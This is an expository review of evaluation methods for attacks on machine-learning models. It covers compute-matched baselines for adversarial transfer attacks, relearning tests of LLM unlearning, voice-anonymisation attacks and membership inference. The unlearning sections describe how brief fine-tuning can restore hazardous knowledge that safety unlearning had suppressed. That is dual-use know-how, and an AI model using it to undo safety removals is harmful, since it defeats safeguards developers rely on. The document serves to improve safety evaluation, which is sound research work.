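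Most of the attacks below are transfer attacks. The attacker cannot see inside the target model, so they compute gradients on a surrogate, a model of their own, and hope that the resulting image also fools the target. The success rate is the share of these images that fool the target.

### Giving the baseline the extra steps

*GADT* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) blurs the image and changes its colour saturation before the usual ten steps. It uses 20 gradient steps to find settings that mislead the surrogate but keep the image close to the original. To test whether the 20 extra steps alone could explain the gain, Ma and colleagues reran the baselines with 30 steps.

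The table averages their results over 24 pairs of a surrogate model and a different target model. MIM is the basic attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. SIM averages the gradients from several rescaled copies of the image.

| Attack | Steps | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| SIM | 10 | 49.2% |
| SIM | 30 | 44.8% |
| GADT with SIM | 20 + 10 | 72.0% |
| MIM | 10 | 68.8% |
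| MIM with fixed blur and saturation | 10 | 80.4% |
| GADT with MIM | 20 + 10 | 85.8% |

Ma and colleagues report that GADT beats every 30-step baseline by at least 5%. For SIM, that holds on every target except a version of the image-and-text model CLIP, where GADT loses by 10 to 13 points. The averages above exclude this target because its ten-step SIM scores are identical to those of another attack in a different table, which looks like a copying error.

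The paper also states that extra steps help the baseline a little, but 30-step SIM scored below ten-step SIM in 29 of 32 cases. Extra steps can hurt transfer because the attack adapts to the surrogate's peculiarities. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of over 100 transfer attacks, an attack with one large step fooled the surrogate 49.2% of the time and twelve other models and defences 28.7% of the time on average. With ten small steps, it fooled the surrogate 99.6% of the time and the others 21.7% of the time.

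That can't fully explain SIM's drop, because its success against its own surrogates fell as well, from 86.0% to 78.3% in one case. The 30-step runs probably used unsuitable settings. Ten-step SIM is therefore the fairer reference, and GADT leads it by 22.8 points instead of 27.2. SIM was also a weak baseline, since GADT with SIM is only 3.2 points better than plain MIM.

The fifth row of the table is more informative than the 30-step runs. The attack in that row applies the same kinds of blur and saturation change as GADT without optimising them, and it takes no extra steps. It achieves 11.6 of the 17 points that GADT adds to MIM, leaving 5.4 for the optimisation. Adding an attack that tries 20 random settings and keeps the best would show whether those 5.4 points require gradients.

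Attacks run for the same number of steps can also differ in how much they are allowed to change the image. In GADT's published algorithm, the limit ε applies to the noise added after the transformation, so the final image can also differ from the original by the blur and the saturation change, which the baseline is not allowed.

### Replacing a step with the extra gradient

An experimenter can also run the new attack for one fewer step. *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, October 2026) studies attacks that limit both the total change to an image and the change to each pixel. Its attack computes one gradient on the unchanged image to map which areas most affect the classifier's output. During the usual 50 steps, it then rewards changes in areas of above-average importance and penalises changes elsewhere.

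This attack has full access to the target, so no surrogate is involved. The table gives success rates on three image collections:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map, 50 steps | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Shuffled map, 50 steps | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Real map, 50 steps + 1 gradient | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |
| Real map, 49 steps + 1 gradient | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

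Replacing one step with the map's gradient left all three rates unchanged, so the extra gradient computation does not explain the gain. That explanation was unlikely anyway, because the steps shrink towards the end of the run and the attack keeps the best image it has found, so losing one step in 50 should make almost no difference.

The shuffled map, which keeps the original map's values but assigns them to random places, tests the more plausible alternative explanation that the gains come only from distributing the changes unevenly. It still produces gains of 4.0, 4.3 and 5.2 points, so uneven distribution helps by itself. Knowing which areas matter adds another 5.4, 9.7 and 7.6 points.

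Shirian and Vadaei also counted the passes through the network. A forward pass computes the prediction, and a backward pass computes the gradient. Their attack needs 51 backward and 103 forward passes, while the two versions of a standard attack called APGD need 50 backward and 53 forward passes. The new attack therefore took about 40% longer than APGD at nearly equal numbers of steps. PMA, another baseline, needs 50 backward and 102 forward passes and takes about the same time as the new attack. The new attack beat PMA by 2.5 to 17.7 points across ten combinations of model and dataset, so extra computation does not explain its lead over PMA.

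A stronger attack than any of these baselines was available. A version of APGD designed for limits on total change, and adapted to the same rules, succeeded 32.6%, 49.2% and 69.0% of the time on one model from each collection, compared with 18.0%, 32.5% and 36.0% for the new attack. The map improves the attack it was added to, but the adapted APGD is the better choice for measuring how vulnerable these models are.

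### What one step costs

A basic step takes one forward and one backward pass. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, put the cost of a 20- to 100-step attack at roughly 40 to 200 times that of an ordinary prediction. Many attacks do much more in each step. They may average gradients over transformed copies of the image or over several surrogates, and they may restart from new random points and keep the best result. For such an attack,

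gradients per image = steps × copies × surrogates × restarts

All four attacks in this invented example would appear in a paper as "ten steps":

| Attack | Copies | Surrogates | Restarts | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| With transformed copies | 20 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| With four surrogates as well | 20 | 4 | 1 | 800 |
| With five restarts as well | 20 | 4 | 5 | 4,000 |

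The mismatch can also favour the baseline. SIM normally uses five copies. With that setting, 30-step SIM computes 150 gradients, while GADT with SIM computes 70 (20 in its first stage and 50 in its second). The step-matched baseline would then have had more than twice the computation.

A better control gives the basic attack 20 copies of the input, each with a little random noise, which it can use to smooth its gradient. Any remaining advantage would then come from the particular transformation. Giving the basic attack 200 steps would match the second row's computation, but it might transfer worse than with ten. An identity-mapping control would not help, because 20 unchanged copies produce the same gradient 20 times.

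*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) compares attacks using the same number of copies per step, and varies that number from 10 to 101, which means 100 to 1,010 gradients over ten steps. Success generally rose with more copies, but some attacks gained much more than others, so the outcome of a comparison can depend on the number of copies chosen, even when it is the same for every attack.

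### Stages that do harm

Matching a baseline's budget assumes that the baseline uses its budget well. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, published in July, questioned this for attacks on vision-language models, which match pictures with captions. Three recent attacks share a pipeline with three stages:

1. Replace a word in the caption so that it matches the picture less well.
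2. Perturb the picture so that it matches the altered caption less well.
3. Return to the original caption and choose a replacement word again, this time against the perturbed picture.

Ren and colleagues removed the third stage from each attack and measured transfer to three other models, with four scores per model.

| Attack | Scores that improved | Average change (points) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
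| SGA | 11 of 12 | +2.9 | 5.6% |
| DRA | 9 of 12 | +0.9 | 3.6% |
| SA-AET | 7 of 12 | −0.3 | 3.5% |

Transfer improved in 27 of 36 cases. Ren and colleagues conclude that all three attacks benefit on average, but SA-AET's average fell slightly. Two of DRA's improvements depend on baseline scores that are lower here than in the paper's other tables. The evidence is strong for SGA and weak for the other two.

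SGA's results suggest that the third stage overfits. Adding that stage lowered the surrogate's similarity score for the altered pictures and captions from −0.083 to −0.093, which is the attack's objective. However, it also lowered the success rate on one target from 35.7% to 32.4%.

Ren and colleagues' own attack, SimVLA, drops the third stage and changes the other two. It succeeded 52.5% of the time on the same target, and restoring the third stage cut that to 45.8%. Dropping that stage therefore accounts for about a third of SimVLA's 20-point lead over SGA. Ren and colleagues also report that SimVLA's running time was about 36% of SA-AET's, but SA-AET ran on a different graphics card, so the ratio partly reflects the hardware.

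### Rankings under shared settings

Large benchmarks rerun many attacks with the same surrogate, images and number of steps. One reason is that researchers often compare new attacks with outdated ones. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) covers more than 30 transfer attacks and reports that earlier software libraries included only a few, most of them old.

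In their review, Wang and colleagues gave every untargeted attack (one for which any wrong label counts as success) ten steps. VMI-FGSM, an attack from 2021, had an average success rate of 52.7%. Of the next eleven attacks in the review's chronological list, seven scored lower than VMI-FGSM, and four of those did no better than plain momentum, which scored 38.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that unfair comparisons made some later attacks look like advances.

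The review gives the attacks the same number of steps, but its ranking still partly reflects how much computation each attack uses per step. VMI-FGSM averages gradients from many points around the current image at every step. EMI-FGSM and SMI-FGRM, which scored 54.7% and 53.9%, also compute several gradients per step, while plain momentum computes one.

The ranking of attacks also depends on the evaluation settings. In *BlackboxBench* (2023), PGN was the best of the optimisation-based attacks when the limit applied to the change in each pixel separately. When the limit applied to the overall size of the change, the variance-tuning method behind VMI-FGSM was best for untargeted attacks, and NI-FGSM was best for forcing a particular wrong label. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) that the ranking of two attacks on language models reversed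 when the response budget changed, although the structure of one attack's search changed at the same time.

### Success as a function of budget

Plotting success rate against budget avoids having to choose a single budget for all comparisons. Suppose an old attack succeeds 50%, 60% and 62% of the time with 10, 100 and 1,000 gradients per image, and a new one succeeds 40%, 60% and 75% of the time. A paper that tested only one of these budgets could correctly report that the new attack was 10 points worse, equally good or 13 points better, depending on the budget.

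The curve also shows how much computation one attack needs to match another, and whether it ever does. Hou and colleagues plotted such curves for an attack that saves computation by reusing a layer's output when its input has barely changed. Its advantage over standard attacks was largest at low budgets, so its main benefit is reaching a similar result with less computation. Their plots may understate the computation it needs, because the attack skips work in the forward pass but still computes a gradient for every layer. If the axis counts only forward work, an attack plotted at 30% of the full computation would need about 65%, assuming that the forward and backward passes require equal computation.

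More steps do not always make an attack stronger, and finding where a baseline peaks requires measuring it at several step counts. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports attacks on six commercial models that accept images. Average success rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then was 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500. With 100 image pairs per model, the later dips may be due to chance, but the 16-point rise almost certainly is not. A rival attack compared with the 100-step version would have been measured against a much weaker baseline.

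Some attacks stop as soon as they fool the surrogate, which hides how many steps they used. *StyleAT* (2026), a study of face recognition, turned off early stopping for one attack and ran it for fixed numbers of steps, starting at 20, to test whether it transferred poorly because it had optimised too long against the surrogate. Longer runs did not reduce its success on other models relative to its success on the surrogate, so the number of steps did not explain the poor transfer in this case.

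For an attack paper, I would put gradients per image on a logarithmic horizontal axis and report forward passes and running time separately. The split of gradients between steps and copies should be tuned separately for each attack at every budget, with equal numbers of tuning trials and several random seeds. The curves should continue until the baseline stops improving, since a gap measured before that point may close with more computation.

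## Fine-tuning a model after unlearning: recovery or new learning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. A developer might want to remove a person's records, a copyrighted book or knowledge that helps people make weapons. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data, called the forget set, would do this exactly, but it takes too much compute for large models. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, divides the alternatives that need less compute into two families. Some update the weights, for example by gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the forget set. Others keep the weights fixed and change how the model runs, for example by altering its inputs or activations.

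A model that no longer gives the unwanted answers may still contain them. In a relearning test, the tester briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and checks whether the removed content returns. If it does, the content may have survived in the weights, or the model may have learned it again from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the forget set cannot distinguish these explanations, because a model that had never seen the content would learn it too.

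Testers can control for new learning by asking about facts that the fine-tuning data does not reveal, or by applying the same fine-tuning to a model that never saw the content.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete only if

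I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The weights after unlearning would then be no different, apart from random variation in training, if the true answer had been 1949. Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Split the forget set at random into T and V.
2. Unlearn both parts.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.

The facts used for fine-tuning must be independent of the facts used to test recovery. For example, knowing when Pac-Man came out does not help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. If fine-tuning an unlearned model on the first date brings back the second, the model must still have contained it.

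Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They applied unlearning to facts written as plain sentences, but fine-tuned and tested the model with four-option multiple-choice questions. Three of their datasets cover facts the model had learned in pretraining: dates of historical events, school and university subjects, and hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. The fourth gives random birth years for invented people, which they first had to teach the model.

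They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on other data. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on harmful text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning

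For the pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%, fine-tuning recovered most of the historical dates.

The recovery rate isn't adjusted for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is still about 81% of the original advantage over guessing.

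For the invented birthdays, by contrast, recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, 35% is not far above guessing.

A failed attack could also mean that the test is too weak to find hidden birthdays. Deeb and Roger checked this with a model in which the birthdays were certainly still present. They taught the model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Unlearning cut accuracy on the forget set to 35%, compared with 82% on other birthdays. Fine-tuning brought accuracy on the forget set back to 83%. The test can therefore find hidden birthdays, at least when a single general mechanism hides many of them. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network.

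The birthday result also depended on whether names in the dataset were unique. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and the attack recovered the birthdays after unlearning. When a conference reviewer asked about the duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the attack could no longer recover most of the information after gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

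Independent facts are hard to collect for real subjects. WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, has pairs of nearly identical questions, so a model could learn one answer from the other. Deeb and Roger filtered its 3,260 biology and computer security questions down to 785, and most of the questions they removed were probably harmless. The method does not suit skills such as programming, because practice on some tasks helps with the rest.

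### Fine-tuning a model that never saw the content

Facts that look independent may still share patterns, and multiple-choice practice may raise scores without adding any knowledge. A never-exposed control measures both effects. It is a model that never trained on the forget set and receives exactly the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model. Then

recovery = (unlearned model's score after − before) − (never-exposed model's score after − before)

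Suppose fine-tuning raises an unlearned model from 27% to 60% and a never-exposed model from 25% to 33%. The never-exposed model's 8-point gain is new learning, so 8 points of the unlearned model's 33-point gain are also new learning and the other 25 are recovery.

Deeb and Roger ran this control on the birthdays, using a copy of Llama 3 that had not been trained on them. After fine-tuning on some of the birthdays (T), its best score on the held-out ones (V) was 31.2%. They normally tried six learning rates and kept the best of six epochs, choosing both by the score on V, so that selection alone could raise the score a few points above the 25% expected from guessing. They had no such control for the pretrained facts, because Llama 3 had already been trained on them.

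Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used both controls together. Their main dataset, TOFU, contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They taught it to Phi-1.5, a small language model, and used gradient ascent to unlearn ten of the authors. The fine-tuning text then mentioned only one book by each of the ten, and the test asked for the others. One author's training text named *Promise by the Seine*, for example, and the model had to produce *Le Petit Sultan*. The never-exposed control was the original Phi-1.5, fine-tuned on the same text. The table shows how many of the authors' missing titles came back:

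| Fine-tuning steps | Never-exposed model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 40% |
| 48 | 0% | 30% |
| 60 | 0% | 20% |

With ten authors, 40% is only four successes, but nobody could guess an invented title exactly, so even one success is good evidence of recovery. The decline with more steps comes from overfitting. After 48 steps, one model answered "Promise by the River Algiers", a garbled version of the title it had just trained on. A tester who measured only at 60 steps would have found half as much recovery as one who stopped at 30.

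Hu and colleagues ran the same control on passages from a Harry Potter novel. Fine-tuning on general facts about the characters made an unlearned model reproduce parts of the passages. A model without the extra training on those passages scored 0.145 for overlap with the originals before the fine-tuning and 0.141 after.

Their test of hazardous knowledge lacks this control, though it would matter most there. They gave GPT-4 each test question and asked for general background on its subject, then used a language model to filter out passages containing the answer. After gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the remaining text raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 24.7% to 47.8%. A German version of the text gave 43.8%, and gibberish gave 25.1%. The gibberish result shows that fine-tuning on arbitrary text is not enough. But background text written from the test questions might help any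 model choose between four options, and measuring how much would require a model that never learned the subject.

Testers can easily find a model that was never exposed to a set of invented facts, since they can use any model released before the facts were invented. For facts from pretraining, they would have to train a new model without them. But Deeb and Roger's results suggest that invented facts, taught late by fine-tuning, are easier to remove than the pretrained knowledge that developers usually worry about.

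### Image generators that relearn more or less than the control

Retraining is feasible for small image generators. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, removed the digit 1 from a generator of handwritten digits (MNIST) and male faces from a generator of celebrity portraits (CelebA). Their own methods, UNO and UNO-S, continue training on the data to be kept while pushing the gradient on that data towards a right angle with the gradient on the forget set. The never-exposed control was trained only on the data to be kept.

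They fine-tuned every model on 20 images from the forget set for 50 steps. A classifier then measured what share of 128 newly generated images belonged to the forgotten class. Let p(t) be that share after t steps for the unlearned model and p_r(t) the same share for the control. The score is

Δp = |p(50) − p(0)| / |p_r(50) − p_r(0)|

A score of 1 means the unlearned model changed as much as the control. A score well above 1 suggests the unlearned model still contained something useful for drawing the forgotten class.

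| Unlearning method | MNIST, digit 1 | CelebA, male faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | not reported |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 0.315 | not reported |
| Feature unlearning (Moon and colleagues) | 0.261 | 1.443 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.288 | 1.329 |
| UNO | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S | 0.288 | 1.529 |
| Never-exposed control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

To the precision given, the MNIST scores are all multiples of 1/111 and the CelebA scores all multiples of 1/70, so the control's output probably changed by 111 of the 128 images on MNIST and 70 on CelebA. Fine-tuning for 50 steps on 20 images taught a model that had never seen a 1 to draw almost only 1s. Without the control, a tester who saw 1s return in an unlearned model would have had no reason to blame the unlearning.

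On CelebA, the same calculation gives a rise of 93 to 107 images for the unlearned models. The original generator produced about 29% male faces, or 37 in 128, so the fine-tuning did much more than restore its old behaviour. Only the margin over the control is evidence of leftover information.

Each score comes from a single run. The CelebA margins of 23 to 37 images are larger than chance variation among 128 images would usually produce, but the choice of 20 training images and the randomness of training add variation that would take repeated runs to measure. All four scores also share one control run, so if that control happened to learn slowly, it would have pushed all of them above 1.

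The low MNIST scores are weaker evidence that the models forgot the digit 1 than Mandal and Gottwald take them to be. A model equivalent to one that had never seen the digit should score about 1, not 0.3. The lower scores mean that unlearning made the digit harder to teach, which could happen whether or not any information about it remained. Gradient ascent scored zero because it had wrecked the generator, whose images were unrecognisable even before the relearning test.

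The ratio is also unreliable when the control barely changes. Hu and colleagues' control stayed at 0%, so computing the ratio for their results would mean dividing by zero. Subtracting the control's change works in both settings.

### A planted secret

A tester who plants a secret in a small model knows exactly what the model was trained on. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a transformer with about 810,000 parameters on ordinary text mixed with a sentence containing a secret number, until it completed the sentence with probability 1.000. One of their edits changes a single attention head and lowers that probability to about 0.0001, but a probe on the activations still detects the memorised text.

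In one relearning test, fine-tuning on the secret itself restored it in one to three steps, and the unedited model met the same criterion just as quickly. This comparison cannot show whether the edit left the secret nearly intact, because the fine-tuning text contains the answer and the unedited model already knew it. A more useful comparison would be with a model that had learned the same background text without the secret. If that model also needed only three steps, we could infer nothing about the edit from the speed of relearning. Deeb and Roger make the same objection to tests that count relearning steps, which usually have no baseline for judging how fast is too fast.

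Neither the edited model nor a randomly initialised control produced the secret after fine-tuning on background text that omitted it. The control result confirms that the background text does not reveal the secret, though there was little doubt about that. A randomly initialised network is also a poor match for the edited model, because it cannot yet write text and might not learn from hints that a trained model could use.

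The edited model's failure to recover is more informative, but it may have failed because background text is the wrong thing to train on. Rupa and Andy also built a version of their model with nine memorised sequences. To apply Deeb and Roger's method to this version, one could unlearn all nine sequences, fine-tune on eight and test on the ninth. Rupa and Andy's model that never memorised the sequences could serve as the control.

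### The argument that the tests are inconclusive

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (June 2025) that many tests put information into the model and then count it as recovered. Their main evidence comes from Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU and so could not have contained information about TOFU's invented authors. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors and tested it on other questions from the same set. Accuracy rose significantly. They conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations that let a model guess some answers from others.

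Such a gain could arise because the model became better at answering multiple-choice questions, or because the correct options share some recognisable feature. The set has ten questions for each author, so a random split would also put questions about the same person on both sides, although Feng and colleagues say the questions are about distinct people.

The never-exposed control addresses this argument, whatever caused the gain. Feng and colleagues' experiment is itself such a control, and the gain it measured should be subtracted from an unlearned model's gain. Their result is a good reason to distrust multiple-choice relearning tests that don't report this control. It does not undermine Hu and colleagues' finding on the missing book titles, where the same small model gained nothing from fine-tuning on text about the authors.

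New learning is also less plausible when the fine-tuning set is tiny. Feng and colleagues cite an attack by Łucki and colleagues on a model trained with RMU to forget hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on five texts from outside the forget set raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five texts cannot contain the answers to well over a thousand questions. They could improve the model's handling of the question format, but the original model already handled it well, as its score before unlearning shows.

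Feng and colleagues extend their argument to attacks that leave the weights unchanged and search for a string of 100 tokens to put before each question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about 1,500 bits. They estimate that 55% accuracy on 1,300 four-option questions needs about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers. Their estimate ignores guessing, and the information-theoretic minimum that allows for it is about 380 bits, which makes their point stronger. But a string with enough room for the answers does not necessarily contain them, and the attackers had optimised this one on fewer than ten questions.

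To show that a string can add knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, then used seven of those questions to optimise a string on the overfitted model. Prepending the string to the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The experiment needs a comparison string optimised on the original model with the same seven questions. If that string worked equally well, the gain would come from drawing out knowledge already in the model.

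Neither control addresses their other objection, that results depend on the answer format. Optimised strings gave 53.9% accuracy when the model chose a letter but 26.3% when it wrote the answer out. Hu and colleagues saw a similar difference when they fine-tuned a model after RMU. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original 51.8%, but written answers improved only from 1.9 to 2.2 on a ten-point scale, against 5.9 originally. When they set the layer that RMU had corrupted to zero before fine-tuning, written answers reached 4.8, so the model still held knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning had failed to recover. A low score in one format is therefore weak evidence of removal, and Feng and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting several formats.

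### Similar wording or a shared topic

If fine-tuning can revive content absent from the fine-tuning text, some property of that text must trigger the recovery. Results on the BLUR benchmark had suggested that text closer to the forgotten topic brought more of it back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, February 2026) found that unequal training budgets could have produced this pattern. BLUR trained models for one pass over each text collection, so models trained on larger collections received more updates.

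Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned on every collection for the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way. The advantage of on-topic text largely disappeared. On a Harry Potter benchmark, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text recovered about as much as descriptions of the characters. But the score measures word overlap with the original model's answers, so part of the rise could come from a damaged model returning to fluent English. Comparing it with the score of a model never exposed to Harry Potter would show how much of the rise to discount.

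Their experiment on TOFU separates wording from topic more clearly. After Llama-2-7b had unlearned ten authors, they tested whether it could give an author's full name from a birthplace and date of birth. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, and the other contained full-name questions with the same wording about different authors. The same-wording set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the same-topic set, on a scale where 1 means identical text.

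The same-wording set revived more names than the same-topic set under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, the same-wording set brought names back within a few updates, while the same-topic set brought back none. The same-topic set did worse even though new learning could have helped it, since its questions include the forgotten names, as in "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?", while the same-wording set names only other people.

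The winning arm therefore already includes the held-out-facts control. Nobody can deduce one invented author's name from another's, and the test counted only exact full names, so the names must have survived unlearning. A never-exposed control would add little here, but it would matter if the test were multiple choice, where practice with the wording alone might raise the score.

Yoon and colleagues also found that unlearning by gradient ascent raised the loss on the answers' nearly identical opening phrase ("The full name of the fictitious author born in...") more than the loss on the names. Fine-tuning on similar sentences restores the phrase, and the model then completes it with the name. Hu and colleagues produced a similar effect with a made-up list of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred. After unlearning, they fine-tuned on text that stopped at "Anthony", and the model began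 to produce "Mark" again. The longest fine-tuning run restored the pair every time when it had appeared seven times in each training example, but the pair never came back when it had appeared only once.

This helps explain why Deeb and Roger's attack works so well, since T and V share a format. It also means a relearning test can miss surviving content if its text is on the right topic but in the wrong format, as may have happened with the background text in Rupa and Andy's test. Feng and colleagues likewise found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when its format matches the one used for unlearning.

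As a defence, Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget set in many forms before unlearning it. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrases, fine-tuning on the same-wording set no longer recovered any names, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. But paraphrasing cut the similarity between the fine-tuning text and the forget set from 0.45 to 0.22, which by their own account of relearning made the attack weaker. A harder test would fine-tune on questions about other authors, paraphrased in the same varied ways.

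## Data, tuning and random variation in comparisons of attacks

A comparison of two attacks can be misleading even if both have the same number of parameters and training steps. The test data may unintentionally reveal the secret, or one attack may have been tuned more carefully. Voice anonymisation researchers have encountered several such problems since 2025.

A voice anonymiser changes a recording so that it seems to come from someone else but keeps the words. Evaluators attack it with a speaker verification system, a network that scores how likely two recordings are to come from the same person. They report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects true matches as often as it accepts false ones. An EER of 50% means the attacker does no better than guessing, and a lower EER means a stronger attack.

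### Recognising speakers from their words

*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to break seven anonymisers. One entry was trained only on text. It broke the rules because its developers had not declared that it used BERT, a language model.

Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Say*, fine-tuned BERT on transcripts from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, to recognise who had read each passage. They then used its internal representations to compare passages read by new speakers. This text-only attack had a mean EER of 35% (33.68% for women and 36.30% for men), while the standard audio attack had mean EERs between 20% and 35% against three anonymisers.

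A perfect voice anonymiser would preserve the transcript exactly, so it could not raise the text attack's EER above about 35% on these recordings. The attack works because LibriSpeech speakers tend to stick to one subject. One speaker's passages were full of words such as "church", "Vatican" and "heretics", and the attack recognised that speaker with an EER of 1.60%. The EER was 16.81% for another speaker, who read about cooking. The attack did no better than guessing for a third speaker, who used military terms in only some passages.

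The audio and text attacks succeed on different people, so subtracting the text result from the audio result does not isolate voice leakage. Against the speaker who read about religion, the audio attack's EERs were 11% to 16%, so it used the words much less effectively than BERT did, if at all. It also recognised some speakers whom the text attack missed. A better control would run the same audio attack on recordings in which everyone reads the same text. The rise in EER would measure how much the attack had relied on the subject matter.

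Changing the dataset also helps. Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* that LibriSpeech speakers can be identified by their vocabulary, and found the problem much smaller in another dataset, EdAcc.

The words spoken in a recording are a confounder when comparing anonymisers, but they matter to someone deciding whether to publish their own anonymised recordings because they can reveal who is speaking. *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026) reports that linguistic cues become more informative as the attacker collects more recordings of the same person, and that tests on single recordings may therefore overestimate the protection.

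### Baselines that never query the model

Membership inference has a similar problem when the experimenter cannot choose the training set at random. Developers of large language models rarely set aside a random sample for such tests, so researchers collect texts that were probably in the training data and look for comparable texts that were not. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate the two groups without using the model at all. They beat the best published attack on all eight datasets they tested, including these five:

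| Dataset | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from 2023 on | Detection at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, all months | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Detection at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
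| arXiv, one month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Detection at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Image captions in English | Captions translated into English | Detection at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Das and colleagues used simple methods. For WikiMIA and BookMIA, they trained a classifier on word counts. For the arXiv papers from all months, they guessed "member" if a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later, and this rule produced no false positives.

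LAION-MI was meant to prevent this by using captions that were, on average, hard for a classifier to tell apart. Some unusual captions were still easy to recognise, and a few of them can determine the score at a 1% false-positive rate.

The word-count classifier had one unfair advantage over attacks that just apply a threshold to the model's loss, because it learned from labelled examples of members and non-members. But a rule for WikiMIA that only checks whether the latest date in a text is before 2023 needs no labelled examples, and it still detected 52.3% of members, more than the best attack.

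Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations don't measure what the models leak. The attacks may still have extracted some information from the models. To find out, an experimenter could train one classifier on the words and another on the words plus the attack's score, using the same labels. Any improvement in the second classifier over the first would have to come from the model. A random split is simpler, and they recommend testing on models that have one, such as those trained on a public collection called the Pile. The blind baseline should then score at chance, and running it is an easy check that the split is random.

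Rewriting members to create non-members would match their subjects and dates, but training on a text can also improve a model's performance on a rewrite of it. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) examines whether language models do better on the published wording of test questions than on fresh rewrites. In one experiment, Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four models on some of the questions. Compared with questions left out of the training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the exact wording and by 19 points on rewrites that the models had never seen. Comparing the two wordings would therefore show only 6 of the 25 points.

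### Attackers with the wrong training data

Confounded data can make an attack look too strong, whereas training the attacker poorly makes the defence look too strong. The person who tests an anonymiser is often its developer, who has little reason to improve the attacker.

Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks and Detection of Overestimated Privacy Protection in Voice Anonymisation*, kept the attacker's architecture fixed and changed its training data. An attacker who trained on speech from an anonymiser called B3 had an EER of 27.05% on B3's output. Attackers who trained on the output of two other anonymisers had EERs of about 37% on the same test. (The paper's text gives 44% for this comparison, but in its table that figure belongs to the B3 attacker tested on the other two.)

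Panariello and colleagues tested an anonymiser they labelled C1. Its equal error rate (EER) was 40.80%, which suggested good protection. When they changed only how they prepared the attacker's training data, the EER fell to 10.38%.

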